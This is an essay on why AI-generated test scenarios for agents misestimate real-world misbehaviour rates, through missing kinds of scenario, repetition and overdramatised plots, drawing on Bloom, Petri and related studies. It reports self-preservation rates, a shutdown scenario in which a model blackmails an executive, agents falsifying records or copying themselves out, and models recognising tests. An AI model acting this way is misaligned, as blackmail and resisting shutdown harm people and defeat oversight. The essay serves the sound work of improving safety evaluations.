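# Coverage gaps and mode collapse in model-generated scenarios for testing AI agents

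## How two-stage evaluations work and what their rates describe

An AI agent is a language model that reads files, sends messages, runs code and operates other software on someone's behalf. Developers and outside researchers want to know how often an agent misbehaves, for example by deceiving its user, resisting shutdown or quietly sabotaging a task. Waiting for this behaviour to appear in real use is slow and risky, so they build situations in which it might occur and observe what the agent does. Writing these situations by hand takes researchers a lot of time, so many teams now have another language model write them.

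These evaluations usually have two stages. First, a language model called the generator writes a scenario, which is everything the model under test (the target) will encounter: the situation, the system prompt (the standing instructions a deployed model receives before any user message), the user, the tools and their outputs. The target then acts in that scenario. After a hundred or so runs, the researchers count how many contained the behaviour and report a percentage. That percentage depends on the generator as well as the target, because a different generator would have written different scenarios, and the same target could have shown the behaviour at a quite different rate.

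### Bloom, stage by stage

A clear example of the pattern is Bloom, an open-source tool from the AI company Anthropic, which Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues describe in *Bloom* (2025). A researcher starts it with a seed, a configuration file containing a description of one behaviour, optional example transcripts, and settings such as the models to use and the length of the conversations. One of the four behaviours in the published results is self-preservation, a system's tendency to keep itself or its goals going, often by resisting shutdown or modification, at the expense of what the user wants. The seed for self-preservation included a transcript from an earlier experiment on blackmail.

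In the understanding stage, a model reads the description and the transcripts and writes a longer account of how the behaviour comes about, why it matters, and what happened in the examples. The later stages reuse this text as context, partly to keep the models on topic and partly so that they don't refuse to write about misconduct.

The next stage, ideation, produces the scenarios. For each one, the generator specifies the situation, the simulated user, the target's system prompt, the environment, and an example of how the behaviour might appear. In the current version, Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, each scenario also includes an outline of a successful run. The generator thus starts with a behaviour and works back to a situation that could produce it. Other pipelines work similarly. *The Shadow Self* (2026), a study of value misalignment in agents, builds its scenarios from a list of motives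 and risky actions, with a step to keep each scenario focused on eliciting the misalignment. An agent then acts in the scenarios, and a judge model reads the result.

In the rollout stage, an agent writes the system prompt and opening message for the target, then plays the user and makes up the tool replies. (The self-preservation runs had no user, only a simulated environment, and lasted five turns.) A rollout ends at the turn limit, or earlier if the agent has already drawn out the behaviour. In one set of 25-turn runs on self-preferential bias, a model's habit of favouring itself when it is supposed to be a neutral judge, 45% stopped early for this reason. A run therefore records whether the behaviour appeared at any point while another model was trying to bring it about.

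In the last stage, a judge model reads each transcript and scores it from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour is present, along with secondary qualities such as realism. Another model then reads the scores and summaries and writes a report on the whole suite. The elicitation rate is the share of runs that score 7 or more. Gupta and colleagues generated three suites of 100 runs for each pair of model and behaviour.

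The scoring seems reasonably reliable. The researchers labelled 40 transcripts by hand, and the scores from their chosen judge, Claude Opus 4.1, had a rank correlation of 0.86 with their own. Agreement was best at the top and bottom of the scale. Forty transcripts is a small sample, but using a threshold of 7 mostly requires a judge that is accurate at the extremes. It is harder to say what the runs are a sample of.

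Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) is the exploratory counterpart to Bloom. A researcher writes seed instructions, each a short brief for one situation, and an auditor model acts them out with the target, backing up to try a different approach when one isn't working. A judge then scores each transcript on dozens of behaviours. Anthropic has since handed Petri over to the nonprofit Meridian Labs, which now includes more than 170 seeds with *Inspect Petri* and refers anyone who wants to measure a single behaviour to the Bloom version.

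### What the rate estimates

Let s be a scenario and f(s) the behaviour rate, the probability that the target shows the behaviour in s (for Bloom, that the score is at least 7). We use a probability because the same scenario can give different results on different runs. When Gupta and colleagues ran each of 50 scenarios five times, some consistently elicited the behaviour and some consistently failed to, while those with intermediate averages varied from run to run.

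Let p(s) be how often the generator produces s. This is the generated distribution, and the suite estimates

Σ p(s) f(s),

the target's average behaviour rate over the scenarios that this generator tends to write. Let q(s) be how often the target meets s in real use, the deployment distribution. The rate in deployment is

Σ q(s) f(s).

The target's behaviour, f, is the same in both sums, so any difference between the results comes from the weights. This requires s to include everything the target can see. A simulated office containing a clue that reveals the test is a different scenario from the real office. In practice nobody can list scenarios one at a time, so the sums run over kinds of scenario. The f for each kind is then an average, which changes if the mix of scenarios within that kind changes.

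The mix of scenarios, p, depends on the generator as well as on the definition of the behaviour. Gupta and colleagues had several models write 100 single-turn scenarios for testing political bias from the same definition. Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok 4 mostly wrote questions that asked for an opinion, whereas GPT-5 and Kimi K2 mostly wrote questions about policy. GPT-5's questions were almost all politically neutral, and Grok 4's leaned towards the Democratic side far more often than any other model's. Giving the generator web search and suggesting that it look at the two American parties' sites turned the set into neutral policy questions. Each of these configurations has its own p, and so its own Σ p(s) f(s) for the same target. This is a good reason for the rule that anyone citing a Bloom figure should cite the seed with it.

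There is also no single q, because a coding assistant and a general office assistant do different work and so have different deployment distributions. Whoever runs a deployed agent can at least examine records of its use. *TraceDance* (2026), for example, draws on 252,557 sessions, collected over six weeks, from the coding agent Claude Code and the general tool-using agent OpenClaw. The Bloom suites were built without such records. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the lack of ground truth about how prevalent a behaviour is as a main difficulty in interpreting their top-level numbers.

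More runs will not close the gap. For a rate near 32%, the standard error is about 4.7 percentage points with 100 independent runs and about 0.5 with 10,000, but both suites estimate the average under p. The error bars on Bloom's charts have the same limit, since they show the spread across three suites that one generator produced from one seed. Anthropic reports a self-preservation rate of 0.85 for Claude Opus 4.1 and 0.10 for Claude Opus 4.5. Both rates come from the same kind of scenarios, so neither measures how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use. Presumably nobody thinks the 0.85 means that Opus 4.1 resists shutdown in 85% of the jobs people give it, because most jobs don't involve a shutdown. The 0.10 is easier to misread because 10% sounds plausible as a rate for ordinary use.

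### Missing kinds, wrong weights, unrealistic scenarios

A generated set can fail to stand in for deployment in three ways, which are worth keeping apart because they need different repairs.

A suite has a coverage gap when q is above zero for some kind of scenario but p is zero or close to it. Whatever the target does in that kind of scenario never enters the suite rate. In the political-bias experiment, for example, the researchers sorted the questions into opinion, policy and cultural questions, and no configuration they tried produced a significant number of cultural ones, so swapping the generator didn't help. Generators also tend to repeat a few situations (mode collapse), which leaves out more kinds. Reweighting the results can't correct for a missing kind, because there are no runs of that kind to reweight.

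A set of scenarios can also include every kind but in the wrong proportions. Sometimes the designers choose the proportions deliberately. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks of agents into 16 types and has 67 scenarios for each, seven built by hand and 60 by expansion with a language model, for a total of 1,072. Across 12 models, a judge found 47.1% of the runs unsafe on average. Since every type has the same number of scenarios, that figure gives each type one sixteenth of the weight, and gives no weight to work in which none of these risks comes up. The average reaches 77.9% where the context is misleading (for example, a summary says that all inspections passed but the underlying records say otherwise), and is much lower where an agent has to accept an interruption. With the same runs but different weights, the overall figure could be anything from the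 lowest type's rate up to 77.9%. Equal weights are a sensible way to lay out a catalogue of risks, but they don't describe anyone's workload, and Jia and colleagues say that evaluation in real environments remains necessary. If q is known, recalculation can correct wrong weights, but it can't correct the other faults.

The remaining fault is a detail within a single scenario that could not occur in real use, which makes q(s) zero, so f(s) describes a situation the target will never meet. Anthropic lists several examples from Petri: messages dated 2024 shown to a model whose training data runs later, tools with vague names like process_financial_data and no hint of how they might work, and simulated users who ask leading questions. A target may take such details as signs of a test and behave accordingly.

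A careful reader can spot an unrealistic scenario from one transcript. A judge model can too, up to a point, which is why Petri Bloom has its judge score realism separately from the behaviour. But no single transcript can show that some kinds of scenario are missing or wrongly weighted, because those are properties of the whole set.

This limits what human realism ratings can establish. In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) assembled 904 scenarios from Bloom, Petri and their own writing, and had five people rate each of 100 scenarios. The overall realism score was 4.10 out of 5, but it averages in whether the user's intent is clear, whether the case matters and whether it tests the intended behaviour. The two questions closest to realism, whether the exchange feels natural and whether it is likely in real use, got the lowest marks, 3.91 and 3.86. Petrova and Burden attribute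 the modest score for likelihood in real use to some scenarios being deliberate stress tests that were never meant to represent typical use.

Even if every scenario had scored a perfect 5, 166 of them, or 18% of the set, would still be about scheming (power-seeking, long-run sabotage and the like), because that is how many the researchers included. The raters looked at scenarios one by one, and nobody asked them whether 18% was the right share.

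A suite can contain a very different share of conflicts from the deployment it tests, even when every scenario is real. In an invented example, a deployment has a million sessions, and a thousand of them contain a sharp conflict between the agent's instructions and somebody's interests. If an evaluator copies 80 of those sessions word for word into a suite of 100 scenarios, conflicts make up 80% of the suite but only 0.1% of the deployment.

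### Two models in the wrong order

Even when the suite rate is too high for every model, comparing rates sometimes shows which model is safer. Anthropic takes a similar view of Petri, whose scores it calls "rarely useful in absolute terms" though generally informative in relative ones. The example below, in which all the numbers are invented, is a case where the comparison fails.

| Kind of scenario | Share of deployment (q) | Share of generated suite (p) | Model A misbehaves | Model B misbehaves |
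|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine task | 95% | 5% | 0.1% | 1% |
| Ambiguous instructions | 4.9% | 15% | 2% | 2% |
| Sharp conflict | 0.1% | 80% | 40% | 10% |

Model A's misbehavior rate is 0.05 × 0.1% + 0.15 × 2% + 0.80 × 40%, or 32.3%, on the suite and 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.049 × 2% + 0.001 × 40%, or 0.23%, in deployment. The same calculations for model B give 8.4% and 1.06%. A therefore misbehaves nearly four times as often as B on the suite, but B misbehaves about four and a half times as often as A in deployment.

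This result can occur even when the runs and scoring are faultless. Sharp conflicts account for 99% of A's suite rate but only 17% of its deployment rate. Routine tasks account for 90% of B's misbehaviour in deployment, but the generator rarely writes them. A suite of 100 scenarios has five, so B would misbehave on a routine task in about one suite out of twenty. No single factor converts suite rates into deployment rates, because A's suite rate is about 139 times too high and B's is about 8 times too high.

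Over a million tasks, A misbehaves 2,330 times and B 10,580 times, but in sharp conflicts A misbehaves 400 times and B 100 times. If sharp conflicts are the cases where someone gets badly hurt, A is the more worrying model, and the suite was reasonable because it identified A. A suite drawn in proportion to use would include only about one sharp conflict per thousand runs, so oversampling is a good way to study rare and dangerous situations. But it is a mistake to read the blended figure of 32.3% as a frequency, or to use it to decide which model will misbehave less often across all its work.

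A reversal like this can happen only if each model does better than the other in some kinds of scenario, because if A were at least as good as B in every kind, no choice of weights could put B ahead. There is some evidence that rankings of real models hold up. Gupta and colleagues compared four Claude models on self-preferential bias under different set-ups and measured how well the rankings agreed using Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. They got 0.66 when they varied the number of example transcripts and 0.63 when they varied the length of the conversation, but only 0.38 when they varied the evaluator's reasoning effort. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked as the least biased nearly every time, while the other three changed places. In all of these configurations, though, a model had still written the scenarios to bring the bias out.

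Petrova and Burden tested 24 models on 37 behaviours and found that 95.3% of the correlations between behaviours were positive, so models that did well on one behaviour tended to do well on the others. If the same held across kinds of scenario, crossings would be fairly rare. But they built their scenarios to put models under pressure, so the correlations don't show how the models compare on routine tasks, where model B goes wrong.

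## Why generator models repeat the same situations

Mode collapse can make a generator leave routine tasks out of a test suite without anyone asking it to. Language models also repeat themselves when they write stories or jokes, although many other outputs would fit the request just as well. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked for short stories beginning "Without a goodbye", and in all three that they print in *Verbalized Sampling*, a woman named Elara vanishes and her side of the bed is cold. Each story is acceptable on its own, so a reader has to see several to notice the repetition.

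Most research on mode collapse covers stories, personas and survey answers, not scenarios for testing agents. Like stories, scenarios have a setting, characters and a plot, so the same causes probably apply, though the effects may differ in size.

### Raters prefer familiar text

A language model starts as a base model, trained only to predict the next word in a huge body of text, and base models produce quite varied text. Developers then train it on examples of good responses (supervised fine-tuning), and after that on people's preferences. Raters compare or score responses, a reward model learns to predict their scores, and training pushes the language model towards responses with a high predicted score. Zhang and colleagues argue that raters have a typicality bias, meaning that they tend to favour the more familiar of two equally good responses. Psychologists have similarly found in other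 settings that people judge text that is easy to process to be truer and better.

The rest of the argument is a little algebra. Let b(s) be the probability that the base model writes scenario s, and let u(s) be the scenario's true quality. The model of the reward is

r(s) = u(s) + α log b(s),

where α is the strength of the bias. (The original also has a noise term, which is the same for every response to a given request and so drops out.) Training looks for the distribution with the highest average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the base model. If the penalty has weight β, a standard result gives the solution: a distribution proportional to b(s) exp(r(s)/β). Substituting the reward into this gives

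t(s) ∝ b(s)^γ exp(u(s)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β,

where t(s) is the probability that the trained model writes s. Any positive α makes γ greater than 1. Among scenarios of equal quality, the factor exp(u(s)/β) is the same for all of them and cancels, so the trained model's probabilities are proportional to the base model's raised to the power γ. That case matters here because a request for a test scenario has a great many equally good answers. Where quality differs the factor stays in, and a rare scenario can still win if raters think it much better than the usual ones.

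Suppose, with invented numbers, that a base model writes three scenario families 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, and that γ is 2. Squaring these shares gives 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04. Dividing each square by their sum, 0.38, gives the trained model's shares of 66%, 24% and 10%. Rare families shrink by a much larger factor. If the third family had 19% and a fourth had 1%, the fourth would appear about once in a suite of 100 scenarios from the base model. The trained model would write it less than 0.03% of the time, so only about one suite in 38 would contain it.

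The power applies to individual scenarios, not to whole families as in this example, so a family that spreads its probability over many scenarios loses more than one with a few stock versions. If one family has 50% spread evenly over 100 scenarios and another has 20% spread evenly over four (again, invented numbers), squaring makes the second family four times as common as the first. Ordinary work varies in many small ways, while stories about an AI learning it will be replaced probably have far fewer stock versions, so the sharpening may reduce the share of routine tasks in particular.

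Zhang and colleagues tested whether α is above zero using HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with the same correctness rating. On average, the response to which a base model assigned higher probability also got the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 ± 0.07 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with GLM 4.5.

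This is good evidence for the direction of the effect, but it doesn't establish its size. Two responses can be equally correct while one is clearer, and clearer text may well be more probable too, so part of the estimated bias could reflect a real difference in quality. The power γ also depends on β, which developers choose. The researchers fitted α to the average log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word), whereas the formula uses the probability of the whole response. So 2 is only an illustrative value.

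Another result in the same work also shows that typicality bias can't fully explain the repetition. The Tulu 3 models are public at each stage of their training. Zhang and colleagues had the model from each stage write poems, then scored how much the poems differed on a scale from 0 to 100%. The base model scored 45.4%, the model after supervised fine-tuning 20.8%, and the model after preference training 10.8%. So 24.6 of the 34.6 points were lost before preference training began. Preference training still had a large effect, roughly halving the diversity that remained.

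The cause of the narrowing in the earlier stage is less clear. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues attribute part of it to the chat template, the fixed markers that separate the user's turns from the model's, and report that these markers alone constrain the output considerably. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) disputes that supervised fine-tuning inherently narrows output. In its experiments, some models were more varied than the data they were meant to match, and fine-tuning could raise or lower variety towards that of the data, depending on the model and the dataset. If that's right, Tulu 3 lost variety because of its developers' training data and methods, and another developer's model could lose less.

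Developers have had little reason to prevent this loss of diversity. *Towards Benchmarking LLM Diversity & Creativity*, an essay on the models of 2024, points out that benchmarks score each output in isolation, so a model that gives the same good answer every time loses no points.

### Separate calls have no memory of each other

The simplest way to get 100 scenarios is to send the same request 100 times. Each call starts with no record of the others, so the model can't avoid scenarios it has already written. If its output distribution is sharpened, it returns its default scenario nearly every time. Each response can be a good answer to the request even when the full set has almost no variety. In the slides for *SimpleStrat*, a method for diversifying output, a model asked to play rock paper scissors answers "rock" 99 times out of 100.

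Telling the model to vary its answers has limited effect because every call gets the same instruction. *String Seed of Thought* reports that even when the prompt lists the options and states how often each should come up, the answers over repeated calls often don't match those frequencies. Similarly, 100 calls that each ask for "an unusual industry" could all return the same one.

Models can often still produce the answers they leave out. Zhang and colleagues found that models asked to name a US state, one call at a time, mostly return a few, such as California and Texas. But when a prompt asks for all the answers to a simple question at once, the model has its earlier answers in context. In an appendix to *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), lists of up to 100 answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and from GPT-4o both reached about 92% coverage. Zhang and colleagues' remedy,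 verbalized sampling, also has the model write several responses in one call, each with a probability.

Repetition is also a problem outside fiction. Zhang and colleagues had two models write 1,000 competition mathematics questions each by direct prompting, then trained smaller models on them. The smaller models' average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks fell from 32.8% to 30.6%, and the researchers suggest that the narrow range of questions caused the drop.

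### Examples pull the output towards themselves

A language model continues the text in its prompt, so an example there makes similar text more likely. The evidence for this cause is thinner than for the others. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (Huang, Diggans and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which models given a few worked examples favoured the labels that were most common or most recent among them. Choosing a label is a much smaller task than writing a scenario, so the finding may not carry over to scenario generation.

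Still, the pipelines leave plenty of opportunity for this kind of repetition. In Bloom's self-preservation suites, every scenario is based on the same blackmail transcript and the same model-written account of the behaviour. If that account describes self-preservation as a response to an engineer threatening a shutdown, few scenarios are likely to show an agent quietly extending its own permissions during a database migration. Keeping the models on topic in this way also narrows the range of scenarios.

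### Repeated plots, and how narrowness grows during a rollout

*Echoes in AI* (Xu, Jojic and colleagues, 2025) examines repetition in a story's events rather than its wording. In one test, the researchers gave GPT-4 the beginning of a very short story by Franz Kafka, in which a man hurrying to the station asks a policeman the way, and sampled 100 continuations. In Kafka's ending, the policeman tells the man to give it up and turns away. None of the continuations resembled that ending. In 50 of them the policeman tells the man to take the second left, in 18 the second right, and 16 mention a bakery. The wording varies between continuations, so a check for repeated wording would miss most of this repetition.

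The main experiment used 100 human-written stories, half from an online writing forum and half from summaries of television episodes, along with stories that GPT-4 and LLaMA-3 wrote from the same openings. Xu and colleagues cut each story off at successive points, sampled 20 new continuations from each point, and had GPT-4 check whether the original's next events appeared in them. The continuations often repeated events from the model-written stories but rarely those from the human-written ones. The scores barely changed across 20 versions of the instructions. The sampling settings exaggerate the repetition somewhat, because the researchers restricted the model at each step of the new continuations to the most likely words that together make up half the probability.

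The finding most relevant to multi-turn tests is that the more of a model-written story the model was given, the more often its continuations repeated what came next in that story. A conventional opening leads to a conventional middle, and together they make the ending predictable.

A rollout works in much the same way, since each simulated message or tool reply becomes context for the next. As an invented example, suppose a simulated user gives a stock reply at 80% of turns and real users do so at 50%. If the turns are independent, 33% of simulated five-turn conversations consist entirely of stock replies, compared with 3% of real ones. A 1.6-fold excess at each turn therefore becomes a more than tenfold excess of all-stock conversations. If a stock reply also makes the next one more likely, as the story experiment suggests, the excess is even larger.

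Interaction between models may add to the repetition. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* studied groups of models that generate ideas together and found that groups whose members communicate more densely converge sooner. It traced the convergence mainly to the structure of the interaction rather than to weaknesses in the models. An evaluator and a target also read and answer each other's text throughout a rollout, although they aren't generating ideas together.

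### Simulated users who resemble each other

An obvious fix is to give each simulated user a detailed profile. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works in *The Chameleon's Limit*. They had eight models play 1,144 personas, each with 26 attributes such as age, country, political leaning, social class and hobbies. In each role, the model completed a 44-question personality inventory, rated 131 ethical scenarios and wrote three short self-introductions. For comparison, the researchers had inventory answers from 2,058 real people in the United States.

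The simulated personas' answers clustered together. A real person counted as covered if at least one persona's answers fell within that person's neighbourhood, a region defined by the nearest other people. The share of people covered ranged from 0.80 for the best model to 0.06 for the worst. Increasing the number of personas from 50 to 1,100 helped very little, so the gap comes from the model itself. One role-playing model, CoSER-Llama-8B, used only three of the five possible answers on the personality questions and gave the middle one 83.7% of the time.

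In the self-introductions, the models on average mentioned the persona's gender 89% of the time and country 86%, but age only 30% and social class 23%. A suite built on such profiles could include users from many countries who all behave as if they had the same amount of money. More detailed profiles may make the problem worse. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues, 2026) found across several models that longer and richer persona descriptions made the personas harder to tell apart, both in the models' internal representations and in their behaviour.

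When the models did follow the assigned traits, they exaggerated them. Xiao and colleagues compared personas with high and low levels of a trait. In every model that followed its instructions closely, the gap was more than six standard deviations, and psychologists call a gap of two "huge". A request for an impatient user may therefore produce either a caricature of impatience or the usual polite user with the word "impatient" in the profile.

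The eight models include none of the large proprietary systems that evaluators often use as generators. They also include no base models, so the study can't show how much of the bunching comes from training after the base stage. The amount of bunching depends on the task. CoSER-Llama-8B was the most clustered model on personality but the most varied on the ethical scenarios by two of the study's measures. Qwen3-4B, which had the 0.80 on personality, was the least varied on the ethical scenarios and gave the same answer for all 1,144 personas on 17 of the 131 scenarios. A generator can do well on one kind of variety and badly on another, so evaluators need to check it on the kind of material they are asking for.

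Simulated people can also be persuaded too easily. Zhang and colleagues had models play the person being persuaded in conversations about donating to charity, using a dataset that records what real participants gave. Verbalized sampling produced donations closer to the real distribution than ordinary prompting did, along with more of the resistance and changes of mind that real people show. Testing a target only with cooperative users is rather different from testing it with users who argue.

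### Different models, similar defaults

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to doubt that a team can avoid repetition by combining generators that each have their own favourites. The researchers extracted about 26,000 open-ended requests, such as asking for a metaphor or a slogan, from a public collection of real chatbot conversations. They chose 100 of these requests and sampled 50 responses to each from more than 70 models, with detailed results for 25 of the models. They compared responses using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that another model assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Identical texts have a similarity score of 1.

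When a single model answered the same request 50 times, the average similarity among its responses was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, the 1,250 responses formed two visible clusters, a large one around time as a river and a small one around time as a weaver. The 50 most similar responses to each request came from about eight models on average, whereas they would all have come from one model if every model had its own style.

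Jiang and colleagues warn that responses paired at random from different requests, which scored between 0.1 and 0.2, aren't a matched baseline for the 0.8 similarity score. Any two metaphors about time share a topic, even when different people write them. A fairer comparison would be fifty people answering the same request. The repeated river and weaver metaphors are more convincing than the average scores, because anyone can think of other metaphors for time.

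In the story experiment, Xu and colleagues also found that GPT-4 repeated LLaMA-3's plots nearly as often as LLaMA-3 did. They checked how often events in LLaMA-3's stories appeared in GPT-4's continuations. Compared with using LLaMA-3's own continuations, this raised uniqueness scores by only 0.6 points on the television plots and 1.6 on the forum stories, while human-written stories scored more than 6 points above LLaMA-3's. Jiang and colleagues don't settle on a cause, but mention shared training data and training on other models' output as possibilities.

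Other studies find that models differ a good deal. Huang and colleagues gave nine models a list of 300 American airports and asked how likely a given traveller was to choose each. Each model's top choices settled after a few calls, but the top-five lists from three sizes of Llama overlapped by 12% or less on average, and their most likely destination matched between 5% and 30% of the time. In *Epistemic Diversity and Knowledge Collapse in Large Language Models*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) compared the factual claims that different model families make about the same topics. They found high divergence and suggest that prompting several models may widen the range.

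These findings conflict less than they seem to. The choice of five airports out of 300 is a matter of detail, and models can differ in details while sharing a theme. For example, two generators might both default to an office assistant that discovers it is about to be replaced, but place it in different companies with different managers. The political-bias experiment with Bloom is consistent with this, since the generators differed in their mix of questions but all neglected the cultural ones.

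Using two generators equally averages their probabilities for each kind of scenario. A kind that makes up 20% of one generator's output and none of the other's makes up 10% of the combined output, which is an improvement for a team that had been using only the second. A kind that both leave out is still missing. Mixing is worth doing, especially since it takes little effort, but evaluators should choose the models by comparing what they write for the request at hand. The title of *No Single Best Model for Diversity* implies that no one model is the most varied for every request.

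### Why a higher temperature helps little

Raising the temperature is the usual way to make a model's output more random. Sampling at temperature T raises each possible next token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results. At a temperature of 2, this means taking square roots, which seems to be exactly what is needed to undo training that has squared a distribution. Applied to the families in the worked example, it would turn 66%, 24% and 10% back into 50%, 30% and 20%.

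Raising the temperature damages the text well before it makes the plots varied, because temperature acts on every token separately and only a few tokens determine the plot. As an invented example, suppose one word in a 300-word scenario determines the plot, with a probability of 99.9% for the default plot and 0.1% for an alternative. Suppose also that each word has a 1% chance of being wrong in a way that damages the text. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 increases the probability of the alternative plot to about 1%, which is one scenario in a suite of 100. It also increases the chance of a wrong word to about 4.5%, so the average scenario has 13 damaged words instead of 3.

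Experiments broadly support this. Jiang and colleagues combined a temperature of 2 with min-p sampling, which keeps the text coherent by discarding tokens much less likely than the most likely one. The share above 0.8 similarity fell from 79% to 61.2%, but most responses remained close to each other. Yun and colleagues also report that the collapse persists at high temperatures. In the airport study, Huang and colleagues found that temperature mostly changed the unlikely choices. The top-five lists from repeated calls overlapped by 0.93 at a temperature of 0.2 and by 0.81 at 1.0, where 1 means identical lists.

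A team that already samples at a temperature of 1 has little more to gain from adjusting it. Zhang and colleagues tested six temperatures between 0.4 and 1.4 on poem generation, and verbalized sampling balanced variety and quality better than direct prompting across the range.

### Newer models and smaller models

The best evidence that model output is becoming more varied comes from Wright and colleagues. They had 27 models write informational text on 155 topics using 200 prompts taken from real users' requests. They split the responses into about 70 million claims, grouped claims with the same meaning, and calculated an effective number of distinct claims per topic, which weights each claim by how often it occurs. This number has risen since 2023 in three of the four model families, most sharply in models released after March 2025, such as Gemma 3 and GPT-5. GPT-5 had the most varied output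 of any model in the study, but its score of 2,621 was still below the 3,110 for the first 40 pages of a web search, and the method understates the search figure.

Within a family, smaller models made more varied claims than larger ones. Huang and colleagues saw something similar with airports. Over 20 calls, the smallest Llama model named 100 different destinations, the middle-sized one named 32, and the largest named 54. A team that picks the most capable model as its generator may give up variety for quality, although some of a small model's extra variety could be errors.

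Giving the models outside material made a bigger difference than model size did. When Wright and colleagues added passages from web pages to the prompt, the effective number of claims rose by about 657, from about 940. The gain was larger for countries whose search results were more varied.

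## How generated scenarios become more dramatic than ordinary use

Scenarios generated for safety tests tend to have higher stakes, sharper conflict and more obvious temptations than the target meets in ordinary use. This dramatisation is distinct from repetition. A hundred near-identical scenarios about renaming files would make a suite narrow but not dramatic. Dramatisation enters the pipeline at several points, and researchers introduce some of it deliberately.

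### The request, the filter and the rewrite

Much of the drama comes from what the generator is asked to produce. Bloom's generator starts with a behaviour and writes scenarios to elicit it, so a routine task such as reformatting spreadsheets would not meet the request. People who write seeds for Petri by hand work in a similar way. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), which accompanied the tool's second version, advises them to list possible misbehaviours, draft instructions that might elicit each one, and drop the drafts that seem unlikely to give an informative signal. It also suggests trying drafts on older models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which misbehave more readily, to see whether the drafts can elicit anything.

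A trial run like this acts as a filter. If the filter keeps scenario s with probability k(s), the scenarios that survive follow a distribution proportional to p(s) k(s). Suppose researchers run each draft once and keep it only if the behaviour appears. Then k(s) equals f(s), and the behaviour rate on fresh runs of the surviving scenarios is

Σ p(s) f(s)² / Σ p(s) f(s).

The rate after filtering is higher than the original rate, Σ p(s) f(s), whenever f differs between scenarios. Suppose half the drafts are calm, with a behaviour rate of 2%, and half are tense, with a rate of 60%. The rate over all the drafts is 31%. After the filter, 97% of the scenarios are tense and the rate is 58%, although the target is the same. Filtering with an older model also raises the rate, but by less, if the old and new models tend to fail in the same scenarios.

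Some pipelines also rewrite calm drafts to make them more tense. *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that break ethical rules to stay useful. Its generator, Gemini-3-Flash, receives a domain (coding, cybersecurity, finance or healthcare) and a motive (self-preservation or loyalty to some party), and writes a story in which the motive conflicts with the rules. A discriminator model then scores how intense the conflict is. The appendix sets the pass mark for stories at 9.5 out of 10, while the main text gives a general threshold of 9.0. A story that falls short goes back to the generator with feedback, for up to four rewrites.

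The pipeline then adds evidence that matches the story, such as logs and emails, and gives the target six tools. Using any of three tools complies with the rules, and using any of the other three breaks them. Each set has one tool that ends the run. The target must use exactly one tool per turn, so half of its options are always violations. In one cybersecurity scenario, it can report a breach to the regulator or commit a falsified ledger. After a final check for logical consistency, the pipeline compiles everything into prompts.

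Wang and colleagues chose the settings for their main experiment to bring out as much misalignment as possible. The generator was instructed to put human lives, massive funds or a company's survival at risk. The target was instructed to put one party's interests first, even if that meant bypassing restrictions. With 16 scenarios and 25 runs of each, misalignment rates for ten models ranged from 22.4% to 98.2%, with eight above 65%. Gemini-3-Flash, which had also written the scenarios and simulated the environment, had the highest rate.

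Wang and colleagues then changed the settings one at a time and found that different elements of drama affect the misalignment rate in different directions. Reducing the stakes from lives and fortunes to small fines raised the rate from 70.3% to 88.2%. Replacing the explicit instruction with a vaguer one about creating value for the same party lowered it to 44.2%. The rate was 64.1% when the simulated system blocked violations and 98.7% when it gave only mild warnings. An evaluator who reduces only the stakes could therefore end up with a suite that sounds calmer but has a higher misalignment rate.

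None of these conditions resembles a routine job, though. Even the low-stakes prompt specifies an environment that "looks normal but hides conflicts of interest", so the experiment compares conflicts over large sums with conflicts over small ones.

### Plots with no spare parts

A generator probably also learns habits from fiction, because its training text contains many stories but relatively few complete records of uneventful office work, most of which companies keep private. Details in a story usually have a purpose, so if an email mentions an affair, the affair will matter later. This explanation is plausible but untested, though the best-known scenario in the field is built this way.

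People designed that scenario for Anthropic's 2025 *Agentic Misalignment* research. Google DeepMind's *models may behave worse when eval aware* describes a lightly edited version. The target plays Alex, an AI that handles email at a fictional company. From the emails, it learns that Kyle, the chief technology officer, is having an affair and will wipe Alex within seven minutes. Kyle is locked in a server room that no other employee can enter, and the chief executive is on a flight and can't be reached. Alex seems to have been a success, and an email shows that at least one employee is unhappy about the wipe. Each detail either makes the wipe look suspicious or rules out a way to stop it, leaving only blackmail.

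In one run, Gemini's reasoning listed the affair, the deadline and the unreachable chief executive, called the combination "a classic puzzle setup", and concluded that the solution was to blackmail Kyle. The plot was enough to reveal that the scenario was constructed, even though the researchers had already cut some sentences that they thought nudged the model towards scheming, such as one that encouraged it to work independently of its user.

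Generated scenarios can repeat the plot of a hand-built example in their seed. Bloom's self-preservation seed, for instance, includes a transcript of a hand-built blackmail scenario, which could make hundreds of generated scenarios similarly dramatic.

The coding seeds in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) mostly involve high-stakes situations, such as a chance for the agent to copy itself out of its environment or pressure to sabotage a competitor. The paper describes these situations as uncommon compared with mundane coding sessions. It gives no count, so the claim rests on the judgement of people who work with such transcripts.

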